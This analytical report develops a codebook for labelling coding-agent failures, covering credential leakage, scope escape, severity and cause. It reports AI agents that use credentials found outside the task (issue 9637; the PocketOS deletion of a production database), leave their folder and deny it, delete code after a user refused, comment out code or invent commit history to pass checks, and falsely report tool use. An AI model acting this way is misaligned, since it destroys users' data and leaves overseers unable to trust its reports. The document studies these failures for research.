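| Where the secret goes | Who can read it there | Is it leakage? |
|---|---|---|
| The harness's memory | Software on the user's machine | No |
| The model provider, through the prompt | The provider | Disputed |
| A session log on the user's disk | Anyone with access to the machine | Not by itself |
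| A log on a shared server | Anyone with access to the server | Yes, if some of them should not have the secret |
| A commit on the user's machine | Anyone with access to the machine | No, but it is a near miss |
| A private repository | Colleagues and contractors | Yes, if some of them should not have the secret |
| A public repository | Anyone | Yes |
| An outside service | The service's operator | Yes, unless the secret was meant for that service |

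The harness can load a secret without the model ever seeing it. The security company Knostic objects in *Claude loads secrets without permission* that Claude Code reads `.env` files into memory without asking. Knostic traces the discovery to Dor Munis, who got an error when logging in and found that Claude Code was using a network setting it had loaded by itself. This may be an unnecessary risk, but it is at most a tool defect, because loading a secret into memory doesn't send it anywhere and the model didn't choose to load it.

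*Claude Code Caches Session History and Secrets in Plaintext* describes a report in Anthropic's issue tracker that Claude Code saves whole sessions to disk, including any keys that appear in them. If a key was already in a `.env` file on the same disk, the session log gives nobody new access, but it does give a thief another place to look. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), by GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, analyses data that malware stole from 6,943 machines. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. A labeller should record the copy in the log as a risk, and as a leak only if someone who should not have the secret could read it.

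Suppose an agent writes a live key into a test file and commits the file, saving that version in Git. Nobody else can see the key until the agent or the user pushes the commit to a server such as GitHub. After that, deleting the key from the file does not hide it, because Git keeps the earlier version. The codebook should record who wrote the key into the file and who pushed the commit, since the agent may have done one and the user the other.

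A key committed to a private repository is less clearly leaked than one committed to a public repository. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Some teams deliberately store keys in private repositories for colleagues who already have the keys. An agent that follows this practice is writing insecure code, but this counts as leakage only if there is some evidence that the wrong person could read the key.

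### Issue 9637 and the model provider

In Claude Code issue 9637, a user asked the agent to find out why part of a web service was returning an authorisation error. According to Al Hasan and Biswas, the agent searched the user's machine for credentials, took secrets from the file `.env.server` and put them into a `curl` command, which sends a web request. They argue the agent should have asked for a test token or simulated the login.

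The web request may be the first of two leaks. Al Hasan and Biswas say that the secrets went to "external API logs", but not whose logs. If the agent sent a key to the service that had issued it, the service already had the key, and whether this was a leak depends on who else could read the service's logs. If the agent sent the key to an unrelated company, it was clearly a leak. In either case, using a key that nobody had offered may be scope escape.

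The user describes the second possible leak in the issue's title, writing that Claude Code "leaks them to your servers". The issue is in Anthropic's tracker, so "your servers" means Anthropic's. When an agent reads a file, the contents go to the provider as part of the prompt, so the secrets would have reached Anthropic even if the agent had never run the `curl` command.

There are good reasons to call this a leak. Anthropic is a separate company, and the user had not asked the agent to send it any passwords. Some developers have promised their customers that no third party will receive such data. The user also can't check what Anthropic has kept, so a careful security team would probably replace the keys. The agent didn't need to see them. It could have written a command that referred to the secret by name, and the shell would have filled in the value on the user's machine.

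On the other hand, Claude Code works by sending parts of a project to Anthropic, and people who use it have accepted that. The provider receiving a secret is also very different from a stranger finding it on the internet. If every such transfer counted as a leak, an agent would leak credentials whenever it opened a settings file that contained them, even if the user had asked it to fix a setting there. The label would then mostly measure how often projects keep secrets in files rather than how carefully agents behave.

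The case for a leak is strongest when the user has tried to block the agent's access. The Register's *Claude Code ignores ignore rules meant to block secrets* (2026) reports that Claude Code read secrets files that ignore rules were supposed to block. The user jankovd describes one way this can happen in *Claude Code can read your plaintext secrets*: rules denying access to a file applied to Claude Code's file-reading tool, but the agent could still read it with a shell command. Blocking every command that can display a file would require a very long list.

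A sensible rule is to give secrets sent only to the provider their own label, "provider exposure", but to count them as leakage if the user or the permission settings had forbidden access to the file. Al Hasan and Biswas mention no such restriction in issue 9637. A labeller working from their account would therefore record provider exposure, and mark leakage through the web request as unknown until they learned from the original issue where the request went. Researchers can publish totals with and without provider exposure, so readers who agree with the user can use the larger total.

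### Comparing 8.0% with 0.2%

Al Hasan and Biswas label 44 of their 547 safety failures (8.0%) as Secrets Leakage. Zhang and colleagues classify 8 of their 3,864 bugs (0.2%) as credential leaks. The first percentage is almost 40 times the second, although both teams used Claude Code's tracker.

Most of this gap comes from the different denominators, because only Al Hasan and Biswas removed tool defects before dividing. Dividing the 44 reports by the 16,586 issues they first collected gives 0.27%, close to the other study's 0.2%.

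The two figures are still not equivalent, because the 16,586 issues include feature requests and questions, whereas the 3,864 are all confirmed bugs. Dividing the 8 by the 26,675 issues that Zhang and colleagues started with gives 0.03%, which is too low to be a fair estimate because they read only the closed issues with a "bug" label.

The categories also cover different things. Al Hasan and Biswas include memorisation, in which a model reproduces sensitive text from its training data rather than from the user's machine. Removing their 12 memorisation cases from the 44 leaves 32, or 5.9% of the safety failures and 0.19% of the collected issues. Some of the 32 may not involve credentials either, since the category also covers other sensitive data and information carried from one session into another.

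Zhang and colleagues define a credential leak as a secret that appears in output or that the product stores insecurely. Insecure storage is usually a tool defect, so some or all of the eight leaks may have nothing to do with the agent's choices. The researchers also attribute 12 bugs to mishandled sensitive data and 7 to data exposed through the clipboard. Each bug has only one cause, so these are 19 different bugs. Some may also be among the eight leaks, so between 19 and 27 bugs, or 0.5% to 0.7% of the total, have at least one of the three labels. Counting leaks accurately would require rereading all the bug reports.

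Al Hasan and Biswas also list "breach" as a consequence in 101 reports. At least 57 of these do not have the Secrets Leakage label, so 101 is not a count of leaked credentials.

### Leaks that never reach a tracker

A user whose key has leaked can carry on working as before, unlike someone who has lost a folder, and may learn of the leak only from an unexpected bill, an intruder or a warning email. GitGuardian sent 2.5 million such emails in 2025 to people whose public commits contained secrets. Some leaks never cause visible harm, and even when someone misuses a key, its owner may not be able to tell where it leaked. The user in issue 9637 was unusual in noticing what the agent had done with the secrets.

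Users who do notice a leaked key have a reason not to post about it. A public issue about a key in a public repository can lead attackers to the key, so the user should at least replace it first. After that, the user may feel the problem is solved and see no need to report it.

People who find security faults in a product also usually report them privately, so the company can fix them before attackers learn of them. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe faults in Claude Code that their team at the security company Check Point had disclosed to Anthropic. One let a malicious project redirect Claude Code's requests to an attacker's server. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026), the requests could carry the user's Anthropic key, and Claude Code sent them before asking whether the user trusted the project.

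GitLab published its advisory on 21 January 2026, when users with automatic updates already had the fix. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists the fault under "Insufficiently Protected Credentials". The fault was a tool defect that required an attacker, so it does not belong in a count of behavioural failures. But it shows that a serious flaw that can leak keys can go from a private report to a public advisory without any user filing an issue about it.

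If a company rejects a privately submitted security report, the report may leave no public record. The security firm Silverfort told Anthropic that any program on a Mac could silently read the login token that Claude Code stores there. Expert Insights' *Disputed Research Suggests Claude Code CLI Leaks Credentials On macOS* (2026) reports that Anthropic closed Silverfort's report as out of scope and maintains that the behaviour is not a vulnerability. Outsiders can assess that decision only because Silverfort published its research.

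### Scanning public code for secrets

Secret scanning checks each new public commit for text that looks like a credential, so it can find leaks that nobody has reported. Some keys are easy to recognise because a service gives them all the same prefix or structure. Ordinary passwords have no fixed form, so the scanner relies on how random the text looks and what surrounds it.

GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, a figure that Ganesan cites. This was 34% more than in 2024, but the number of public commits grew by 43%, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%.

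Such totals also depend on the scanner. For 2024, GitGuardian counted about 21 million secrets, while GitHub's *Understanding your organization's exposure to secret leaks* (2025) reports more than 39 million. The two companies may have searched different repositories or used different rules for what counts as a secret.

A scanner shows that a secret is in a commit but not how it got there. Developers were leaking secrets in commits before coding agents existed. Meli, McNiece and Reaves documented these leaks in *How Bad Can It Git?* by examining billions of files from GitHub. To identify agents' work, GitGuardian looked for commits that name a tool as their author or co-author. It found leaks in 3.2% of commits co-authored by Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public commits.

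That comparison can't show that Claude Code caused the extra leaks. The co-author line means the agent contributed to the commit, but the user may have typed the key. Commits without the line may still contain an agent's work. From April, Claude Code's commits averaged about twice as many lines as others, so the leak rate per line may have been no higher. More than half of GitHub's active developers in 2025 were newcomers. If newcomers use agents more and make more mistakes with keys, Claude Code's rate would be higher even if the agent handled secrets perfectly.

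GitGuardian says the rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for commits by people alone. These figures don't quite fit the yearly average of 3.2%, which can't be higher than the August peak of 3.1% unless the two describe different sets of commits.

GitGuardian warns that the gap between 3.2% and 1.5% "should not be read as a simple tool failure", because developers decide what to push. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), is less careful and states that AI coding tools "doubled the rate of secret leaks". The monitor also logged the whole survey, which covers nearly 29 million secrets, as a single incident.

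Even a leak in a file made for agents may be a person's mistake. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. Users who follow popular setup guides put their keys in these files, and if they then publish the files, they leak the keys without any agent being involved.

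Scanning public commits would have missed the leak in issue 9637, because the agent put the secrets in a prompt and a web request, not a commit.

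## Scope escape

Labellers can recognise a scope escape only by comparing what the agent did with a limit set by the user or the permission settings, whereas a missing folder or a published key is evidence in itself. Users often leave that limit out of their reports. In issue 9637, for example, the agent searched the user's machine for credentials while investigating an authorisation error. Whether that was a scope escape depends on what the user had asked for and what the settings allowed.

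### Three boundaries

Suppose a developer asks an agent to speed up a search page and tells it not to change the database. The harness lets the agent write only inside the project folder. If the agent changes the database, it crosses the boundary the user stated. If it edits a file in another project, it crosses the boundary set by the permission settings. If it redesigns the sign-up page, it breaks no instruction or setting, but it crosses the boundary implied by the task, which doesn't call for that change.

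Permission settings are usually the loosest of these limits, because developers tend to choose them once and reuse them for many tasks. They can therefore allow an action the user would never have agreed to, or block something the task needs. An agent that gets around such a block has crossed the permission boundary, even if the user is pleased with the result.

Recording the boundaries separately is useful because they call for different remedies. A stricter sandbox would stop the edit to the other project but not the sign-up page.

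### What the published categories count

No published category matches one boundary exactly. The table shows the closest ones.

| Category | Study | Reports | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint & Instruction Violation | Al Hasan and Biswas | 221 of 547 (40.4%) | What the user said |
| Authorization Bypass | Al Hasan and Biswas | 100 of 547 (18.3%) | What the settings allow |
| Silent/Unauthorized Actions | Zhang and colleagues | 41 of 3,864 (1.1%) | Any of the three |
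| Unauthorized Modifications | Zhang and colleagues | 38 of 3,864 (1.0%) | What the user said or the task implies |
| File/Directory Access Control | Zhang and colleagues | 33 of 3,864 (0.9%) | What the settings allow |

Not all of the 221 instruction violations are scope escapes. Al Hasan and Biswas also count cases where an agent disregarded a "positive" constraint, meaning an instruction to do something. An agent that skips tests the user told it to run has disobeyed, but it hasn't acted on anything outside its scope. Issue 8549, in which the agent edited existing files despite an instruction not to, is a scope escape. The published total doesn't separate the two kinds.

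The 221 reports may also leave out some broken instructions. Another category, Contextual Forgetting, has 89 reports, and its definition includes overriding constraints that the user set earlier in the session. An agent that forgets an instruction to leave the billing folder alone fits both definitions, and a labeller might record it only as Contextual Forgetting.

The paper describes Authorization Bypass in two ways, and only the stricter description matches the permission boundary. The looser one also covers commands that the agent ran without the user's verification. If the settings allowed those commands, the agent didn't bypass anything. A report can be labelled as both a broken instruction and a bypass, so between 221 and 321 of the 547 reports (40% to 59%) describe at least one of the two.

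Zhang and colleagues gave each bug only one symptom, so their three categories add up to 112 bugs, or 2.9%. The 33 access control faults are the least likely to be behavioural failures. These faults let someone reach files that the product should have blocked, and a user can discover one even if the agent never exploited it.

Al Hasan and Biswas have no category for crossing the task boundary, but their separate record of what agents did suggests that many reports involve it. They count 155 unauthorised modifications during bug fixing and 155 during setup and configuration, compared with 125 and 90 instruction violations respectively. If each report counts at most once per task, at least 30 bug-fixing reports and 65 setup reports describe an unauthorised change without an instruction violation. In some of these, the agent may have bypassed a setting. In others, it probably did something unwanted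 that nobody had forbidden.

### Issue 975: files outside the folder

Al Hasan and Biswas use Claude Code issue 975 as their example of authorisation bypass. The agent left its authorised folder and changed source files in a separate repository for the application's backend. The user complained in the issue title that Claude "escaped current directory and then denied doing it".

The right label depends on what made the folder a boundary. If the harness was supposed to confine the agent to it, the agent crossed the permission boundary, and the harness may have been faulty too. If the user had told the agent to stay there, it crossed the instruction boundary. If the user had simply started the agent in that folder, only the task boundary matters, and the edit might have been reasonable, because a frontend change often needs a matching backend change.

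The study calls the folder "authorized" and the backend "isolated", which suggests a setting but doesn't identify one. Anthropic didn't add its setting to confine Claude Code's file-editing tools to the user's open folders until October 2026, so this user, writing in 2025, may have relied on a limit that the harness enforced weakly or not at all. A careful labeller would mark the permission boundary as probably crossed and check the original issue for the user's settings.

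The denial needs its own label. It is also a reason to define false reports broadly, because a definition limited to claims of having done something would miss an agent that denies what it did.

### Issue 7525: the edit after a "no"

In issue 7525, a developer was building a filter to stop people from registering offensive usernames, so the code contained a list of offensive words. Claude Code treated the list as offensive content and proposed a change. The developer selected "no" and gave it new instructions, but it deleted the code anyway.

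Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the agent's safety training overrode the user's control. That may explain why the model tried to remove the words, but it can't fully explain how the deletion happened. The harness may have recorded the user's "no" as a "yes", which would be a tool defect. Or it may have blocked the first edit correctly, and the agent then made the same change in a way that needed no approval, which would be scope escape. The user would have seen much the same thing in both cases.

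A user who answers "no" to a permission prompt refuses one action, but also tells the agent what result they don't want. A codebook should therefore treat the refusal as covering both the edit and its result. Otherwise, an agent that was refused permission for an edit that deletes a list could delete the list another way without breaking any rule.

The study presents this issue as an example of False Refusal, a category with only 12 reports, because the agent mistook legitimate work for a policy violation. The annotators may have given it other labels too. If they didn't, anyone who counted scope escapes by adding up instruction violations and bypasses would miss this case, even though the user had explicitly said no.

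### The PocketOS database

On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company whose software car-rental businesses use to manage bookings. The production database is the live one that customers depend on. The fullest account is a post by the company's founder, Jer Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, who describes these steps:

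1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database.
3. It searched for an API token, a key that lets a program control an online service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task.
4. It used the token to delete the volume, which held the production data and its backups. This took nine seconds.

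Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete data. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes the same passage about the token.

Railway confirms the main facts. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that nobody had told it to delete a database. Crane says that every Railway token has full powers, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but Railway's process didn't make the choice obvious. A labeller doesn't need to settle this disagreement, because both agree that the token could do far more than manage domains.

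The news coverage supports this account, with some mistakes. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the agent chose to delete the database itself, without human approval. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, ABC News, 2026) adds that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive speaking to Crane, but mistakenly calls Cursor a Railway product and dates the deletion to the Saturday.

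Other retellings change facts that affect the labels. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found a key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, deleted the database, and then searched for the backups and deleted them too. Smith's article was published more than six months later and draws on an interview with the head of a company that sells controls for such keys. In Crane's account, the key was for Railway, and the backups disappeared because Railway stored them in the same volume. A labeller who relied on Smith's article would record the search for backups as a second decision to destroy data, but that search apparently never happened.

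A summary can also omit the evidence of scope escape. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to "misinterpreting a routine task" and doesn't mention the token. This makes it sound as though the agent misunderstood a request, when nobody had requested a deletion. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry is better because it mentions both the staging task and a "broadly scoped API token".

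The agent clearly went beyond its task. A routine job in a test environment doesn't call for searching unrelated files for a key or deleting a storage volume. These actions would have been scope escape even if the volume had held only test data.

The instruction boundary is less clear. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote "you never asked me to delete anything" and claimed to have broken every principle it had been given. But the most specific rule it quoted prohibited destructive Git commands unless the user requested them, and deleting a volume at a hosting company is not a Git command. It also quoted a rule against guessing, which is too vague to mark a boundary. Crane says the project had explicit safety rules, but a labeller would need their full text to decide whether any of them prohibited this deletion.

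It is also unclear whether the agent crossed the permission boundary. Railway's system accepted the token, so the agent did not bypass any restriction there. Crane does not say which commands Cursor's settings let the agent run without asking, so although nobody approved the deletion, the settings may not have required approval.

If a codebook has labels only for broken instructions and bypassed controls, annotators might record the PocketOS incident only as a deletion. The record would then omit the agent's decision to use a key that nobody had given it for the task.

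### Why scope is hard to code

Reporters usually leave out the prompt. A labeller who reads that an agent "changed my config without permission" can usually accept that the configuration changed, but it is much harder to tell whether the user had allowed the change. The request might have been "fix the deployment", which could easily involve the configuration.

Users also give permission without saying so. Someone who asks an agent to fix a failing test expects it to edit source code and probably accepts a new test file, but might object to a new software package. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that carried out "unauthorized structural restructuring" while moving a service to a new setup, and broke other parts of the workspace. The breakage shows that the agent did the work badly, but a migration normally involves some restructuring, so a reader would need the user's request to tell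 whether the agent went beyond what the user had allowed.

Reporters may also describe disappointing work as disobedience. In issue 5854, a user asked Claude Code to fix mismatched data types. The agent made the errors disappear by commenting out code and left notes to finish the job later. In the title, the user accused it of taking the easy way out and "even cheating". The complaint is fair, but the agent was apparently working on the code it had been asked to fix, so this was a scope escape only if the user had ruled out this shortcut.

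The opposite error happens when an overstep turns out well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers often tolerate or correct poor output that doesn't stop their work. They have even less reason to report an agent that fixed an extra bug without being asked. The reports therefore mostly contain oversteps that caused trouble, although an agent that edits unrelated files may be just as careless about scope when nothing breaks.

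### Rules for ambiguous reports

These rules would help labellers to make consistent decisions:

1. Find the limit before judging the action. Copy the user's instruction or the relevant setting into the record. The word "unauthorised" in a report is a complaint, not a limit.
2. Mark the instruction boundary as crossed only if the user had ruled the action out, as in "do not touch the database" or "only edit this file". Failing to do something the user asked for is a separate failure.
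3. Mark the permission boundary as crossed if a setting or a refused prompt ruled out the action and the agent still carried it out. Add a note if the harness may have failed to enforce the limit.
4. Mark the task boundary as crossed if the action affected something outside the request and a competent developer would not have expected it as a step towards the result.
5. Do not treat access as permission. If an agent finds a key or an open folder, it does not gain the right to use it for any purpose.
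6. Judge each action separately, and ignore how much harm it did.
7. Choose "unknown" when the report does not contain enough information.

Consider this invented report:

> I asked the agent to get the checkout page working before a demo. It did, but it also upgraded the payment library, restarted the test server and changed a settings file that two of our other apps use. One of them is now broken. I keep telling it to stay in its lane and it never listens.

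The user doesn't quote an instruction, so the last sentence doesn't establish that the agent broke one. "Stay in its lane" could refer to a precise rule in the project's guidance file or to general irritation in earlier sessions. The instruction boundary is therefore unknown. The permission boundary is also unknown, because the user mentions no settings or refused prompts.

Each of the three actions must be judged separately against the task boundary. An outdated payment library could easily break a checkout page, so upgrading it is a reasonable step. Restarting a test server is a normal way to check a repair. Neither action crosses the boundary on the evidence given.

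The label for the edit to the shared settings file is "unknown" because the report doesn't show whether the agent needed to make it. If the fault was in that file, the agent had to change it to repair the page, although it should have warned the user about the other apps. If the agent could have made the change in the checkout page's own settings, it went beyond its scope by affecting two unrelated apps. The broken app makes the report more serious, but it doesn't show that the agent left its scope, because an agent can break things while staying within it.

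This bug report would count as a possible scope escape but not a definite one. Researchers can publish one total for definite escapes and another that also includes possible ones, and list the task boundary separately because labellers are most likely to disagree about it. If the user had quoted an instruction to edit only the checkout app's files, the change to the shared settings would be a definite scope escape even if the repair had required it, and the agent should have stopped and asked.

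## Judging severity and cause

Labels such as deletion, leakage and scope escape describe what an agent did. Researchers also want to know how much harm each failure caused and why it happened. User reports are a reasonable source of information about the harm, but they rarely contain enough detail to identify the cause.

### The severity scale

Al Hasan and Biswas scored their 547 reports from 1 to 5. They based the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws, and meant it to capture both the damage and the effort of repairing it.

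| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5, critical | Immediate, irreversible harm | Claude Code ran up $2,400 in cloud charges (issue 6916) |
| 4, high | Severe but recoverable, with extensive manual repair | An agent invented a commit history to hide its errors (issue 7268) |
| 3, medium | Silent degradation | An agent got past failing tests by commenting out security logic (issue 5854) |
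| 2, low | Code that is harder to maintain | An agent refactored code for no good reason |
| 1, negligible | Trivial matters of style | The study gives no specific case, but odd variable names would fit |

They scored 176 reports as high and 150 as critical, which makes 326 of 547, or 59.6%.

Issue 6916, the oversized Azure database, is a strange example of immediate and irreversible harm. The charges built up over six months, and the developer could have stopped them at any time by deleting the database. If the developer had checked the bill after one month, the loss would have been about $400, and a rater would probably have given the same mistake a lower score.

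The case is also unusual among reports of financial loss. The study records financial loss in 48 reports and gives overprovisioning as the main cause, but only two reports have the Resource Overprovisioning label, so at least 46 of the losses need another explanation.

### Damage, repair effort and luck

A single score can't separate damage from repair effort, and the two often differ. An agent that wipes a folder does a lot of damage, but the user may restore it from a backup in a minute. A wrong value in a settings file may do little damage but take days to find. Level 3 also depends on whether anyone noticed. Commenting out security logic could expose a live service to attackers, yet it ranks below an invented commit history that destroyed nothing.

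Luck can also change the severity score. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, a developer describes how Claude Code wiped the live infrastructure of a course platform, including two and a half years of students' work and all the automatic backups. The developer paid Amazon Web Services for faster support, and its staff helped restore the database in about 24 hours. A rater would have scored the incident as critical on the first day. After the recovery, it fits the definition of high, although the agent's actions were the same.

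Scores based on early reports will therefore tend to be too high for deletions. They may be too low for leaked keys, because a thief might not use a key until later.

Three separate fields would avoid most of these problems: what the action put at risk, what the user permanently lost, and how much time or money the repair took. The first is the best for comparing how agents behave because it doesn't depend on the user's backups. It can also be used to record near misses, such as issue 9551, in which the agent put a working login system at risk but the user lost nothing.

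The 59.6% also depends heavily on the line between medium and high, and the paper gives no separate agreement score for severity. If another team rated a quarter of the "high" reports as medium, the share would fall to 51.6%. Cohen's kappa in its usual form counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 the same as one between 1 and 5, so a weighted version, which penalises larger gaps more, would be a better test.

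### Severity by task

Among reported failures, 65.1% of those in bug fixing and 68.4% of those in setup and configuration were rated high or critical in severity. These two tasks account for just over 65% of all reports, so if each report belongs to only one task, about 47% of the remaining reports must be high or critical.

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the risk of catastrophic failure "scales directly with environmental autonomy", meaning how freely an agent can change its surroundings. This is plausible, since an agent that edits a live configuration can do more harm than one that writes documentation. But the percentages describe only failures that users reported, so they can't show how likely a task is to go wrong, as the paper acknowledges elsewhere.

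Different reporting habits could produce the same gap. Suppose agents cause 50 severe failures during bug fixing and 50 during documentation, and users report all of them. Users expect some fixes to fail, so they report only 27 of the minor bug-fixing failures, but they report 56 of the minor documentation failures. Severe failures would then make up 65% of the bug-fixing reports and 47% of the documentation reports, even if both tasks were equally dangerous. Session logs are a better source for this comparison because they include failures that nobody reported.

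### One symptom, several causes

Suppose a user tells an agent to leave the billing folder alone, and an hour later the agent edits it. The table gives four explanations.

| Source of the failure | What may have happened | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The prompt contained the instruction, but the model ignored it | The exact prompt, and the same result in other harnesses |
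| Harness | The harness dropped the instruction when it shortened the conversation | The summary that replaced the earlier messages |
| User's settings | A guidance file told the agent to tidy every folder | The files and settings in force that day |
| Interaction | The harness shortened the instruction to a vague note that some models follow and others ignore | The failure disappears when either the model or the harness changes |

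A typical report contains none of this evidence, but Al Hasan and Biswas assigned contributing factors to their reports, allowing several per report. The most common was Instruction Prioritization Failure, with 244 reports (44.6%). Security Criticality Blindness, where the agent treats a password file like any other file, was second with 141 (25.8%).

These labels often restate the symptom. The paper says that in such cases the model's "internal attention mechanism" favours rewriting code over obeying the user's limits, but a bug report can't show what happened inside a model. The unwanted rewrite in issue 7268 could also have happened because the harness lost the user's instruction. The label Tool & API Misconfiguration (134 reports) is easier to defend, because a reader can check whether a software library works on a given server.

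A symptom can mislead a labeller about its cause. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of them to the model itself. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep replies short, which made the code worse. A labeller who read "Opus 4.6 has become forgetful" would probably have blamed the model rather than the bug.

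The change to reasoning effort is also hard to attribute to just the harness or just the user's settings. Users could raise the effort themselves, but most kept the default Anthropic chose.

### Traces, versions and repeated runs

A command trace, the record of each command and its output, can distinguish causes that look the same to the user. In a case from *Failure as a Process* (2026), an agent saw the message "sudo: not found", which means that sudo, a program for running commands as administrator, isn't installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission. A user who saw only that conclusion might have looked for a faulty permission setting, but the trace shows that the agent misread the error.

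The study had 1,184 complete traces of failed runs, so it could classify the decisive error in each. It attributed 57.9% of these errors to agents misusing or failing to check information, 32.8% to a lack of knowledge or ability, and 9.4% to outside obstacles.

Version numbers can help narrow down the cause if someone already knows what changed. In version 2.1.101, Anthropic fixed the bug that deleted earlier reasoning. A report of forgetfulness from 1 April is more likely to be about that bug if it mentions an idle session. But Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause, even with the source code and its own test systems. Two unrelated experiments had hidden the bug from staff who tried to reproduce it.

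Repeating a task with one part changed is the most direct test of what caused a failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends first ruling out faults in the test environment, then changing only the agent, the harness or the environment and checking whether the failure still occurs. If the evidence still doesn't isolate a cause, the label should stay "unresolved", with a note on what evidence is missing.

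Repeating a run once is seldom enough to identify the cause of a failure. Suppose a failure happens in 20% of runs, and a researcher switches to an older harness and gets a clean run. Even if the harness made no difference, there was an 80% chance of a clean run. The researcher would need 14 clean runs in a row before the chance of seeing them all without any effect from the harness fell below 5%.

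Such tests can also show that neither the model nor the harness is responsible alone. In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) ran three small open-weight models in six harnesses on the same 100 programming tasks. When the model Qwen3-Coder failed in the SWE-agent harness, it was stuck in a loop or out of budget 95% of the time. Changing either part lowered this share, to 25% with the model Devstral-Small in SWE-agent and to 32% with Qwen3-Coder in the OpenHands harness.

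Some failures depend on the harness. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that each of three harnesses had a failure pattern that recurred with two models. OpenCode, for instance, tended to run out of time. This was partly due to the test setup, because OpenCode had no turn limit and so couldn't fail by reaching one.

Both studies measured unfinished tasks rather than deleted folders, and Zhao and colleagues ran each combination only once per task. Labelling a failure takes judgement even with a full trace. Two Claude models that labelled the 1,100 failed runs agreed on 71% of them (kappa 0.60). According to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, the best methods for finding the step where a long run went wrong are right only 14% to 53% of the time.

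### Fifteen reports

Al Hasan and Biswas tried to separate failures caused by the model from those caused by the harness. They took 15 reports from the three most common contributing factors and attributed nine to the model and six to the harness, a result they call preliminary.

Nine out of 15 is 60%, but with a random sample of that size the 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 84%. A fair coin gives nine or more heads in 15 tosses about 30% of the time, so the sample can't establish that the model causes more failures than the harness. About 90 random reports would reduce the uncertainty to around ten percentage points either way.

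A larger sample would not make the labels more reliable. According to the paper, public reports rarely include internal traces, so each of the 15 attributions is partly a guess. The paper's examples of harness failures include "unauthorized operations", but an operation can be unauthorised because the model chose it or because the harness failed to block it. The published split also has no category for failures that needed both causes.

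### Bugs that need both a model and a harness

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied those failures in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*. An agent-reactive bug appears only when the model gives a particular response and the harness handles it badly. They collected 32,373 issues from Codex, Gemini CLI, and two frameworks for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. They kept bug reports in which the software had got as far as calling a model, then dropped those with little discussion. Two authors read the remaining 3,037 and found 255 agent-reactive bugs, or 8.4%.

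In Codex issue 13491, a coordinating agent started a helper and gave it a copy of the whole conversation, with a note that the next message was the helper's task. The helper ignored the note, continued as if it were the coordinator, and tried to start more helpers. A model that followed the note would have avoided the problem, and a harness that passed on only the helper's task probably would have too.

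In other cases the model did nothing wrong. A Gemini CLI user's agent wrote a commit message that contained backticks. The harness passed the message to the shell, which treats text between backticks as a command, so part of the message disappeared.

The same model behaviour can produce different symptoms in different harnesses. When a model gave a tool an unexpected value, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 cases. Gemini CLI often returned the error to the model so it could try again, and 13 of its 29 cases became endless retries. Someone who sorted these reports by symptom would learn more about how each harness handles errors than about how the models behave.

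The most common symptom, in 108 of the 255 reports, was a silent error, where the agent appears to work normally but the result is wrong. In Codex issue 6562, the agent said it had started a program, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected the network traffic. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the harness had no record of their use.

Many of the 255 are tool defects, such as a crash caused by a badly formatted reply. The closest to behavioural failures are the 67 in which the model ignored instructions and the 20 in which it made a false statement about what it had done or seen. Of these 87, 72 were silent errors. Requiring plenty of discussion probably excluded many more silent errors, since users can't discuss an error they haven't noticed.

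Chen and colleagues also compared whether users and developers wanted failures fixed in the harness or the model. Users complained about the harness or proposed a change to it in 168 reports (66%), and blamed only the model in seven. Developers merged a harness fix in 62 cases, attributed 39 to the model, and took no clear position in most of the others. When Codex overwrote one user's edits, the user suggested checking whether a file had changed before writing to it. An OpenAI developer said the company had tried this and that the problem had to be "addressed at the model level".

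These positions are weak evidence of cause. Users can suggest changes to an open-source harness but can't retrain the model, so they would propose harness fixes whatever they believed about the cause. A harness fix can also prevent harm that originates in the model. For example, checking a file's version before each write could stop a model from overwriting a user's edits.

### Explanations written by agents

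Reporters often quote an agent's apology as though it established the cause, and researchers sometimes do the same. In Reward Exploitation, an agent pursues a measure such as passing tests at the expense of the real goal. Al Hasan and Biswas illustrate it with an agent's confession from issue 5854: "I was taking shortcuts by commenting out code". The commented-out code is good evidence of what the agent did, but the confession adds little evidence of why it did so.

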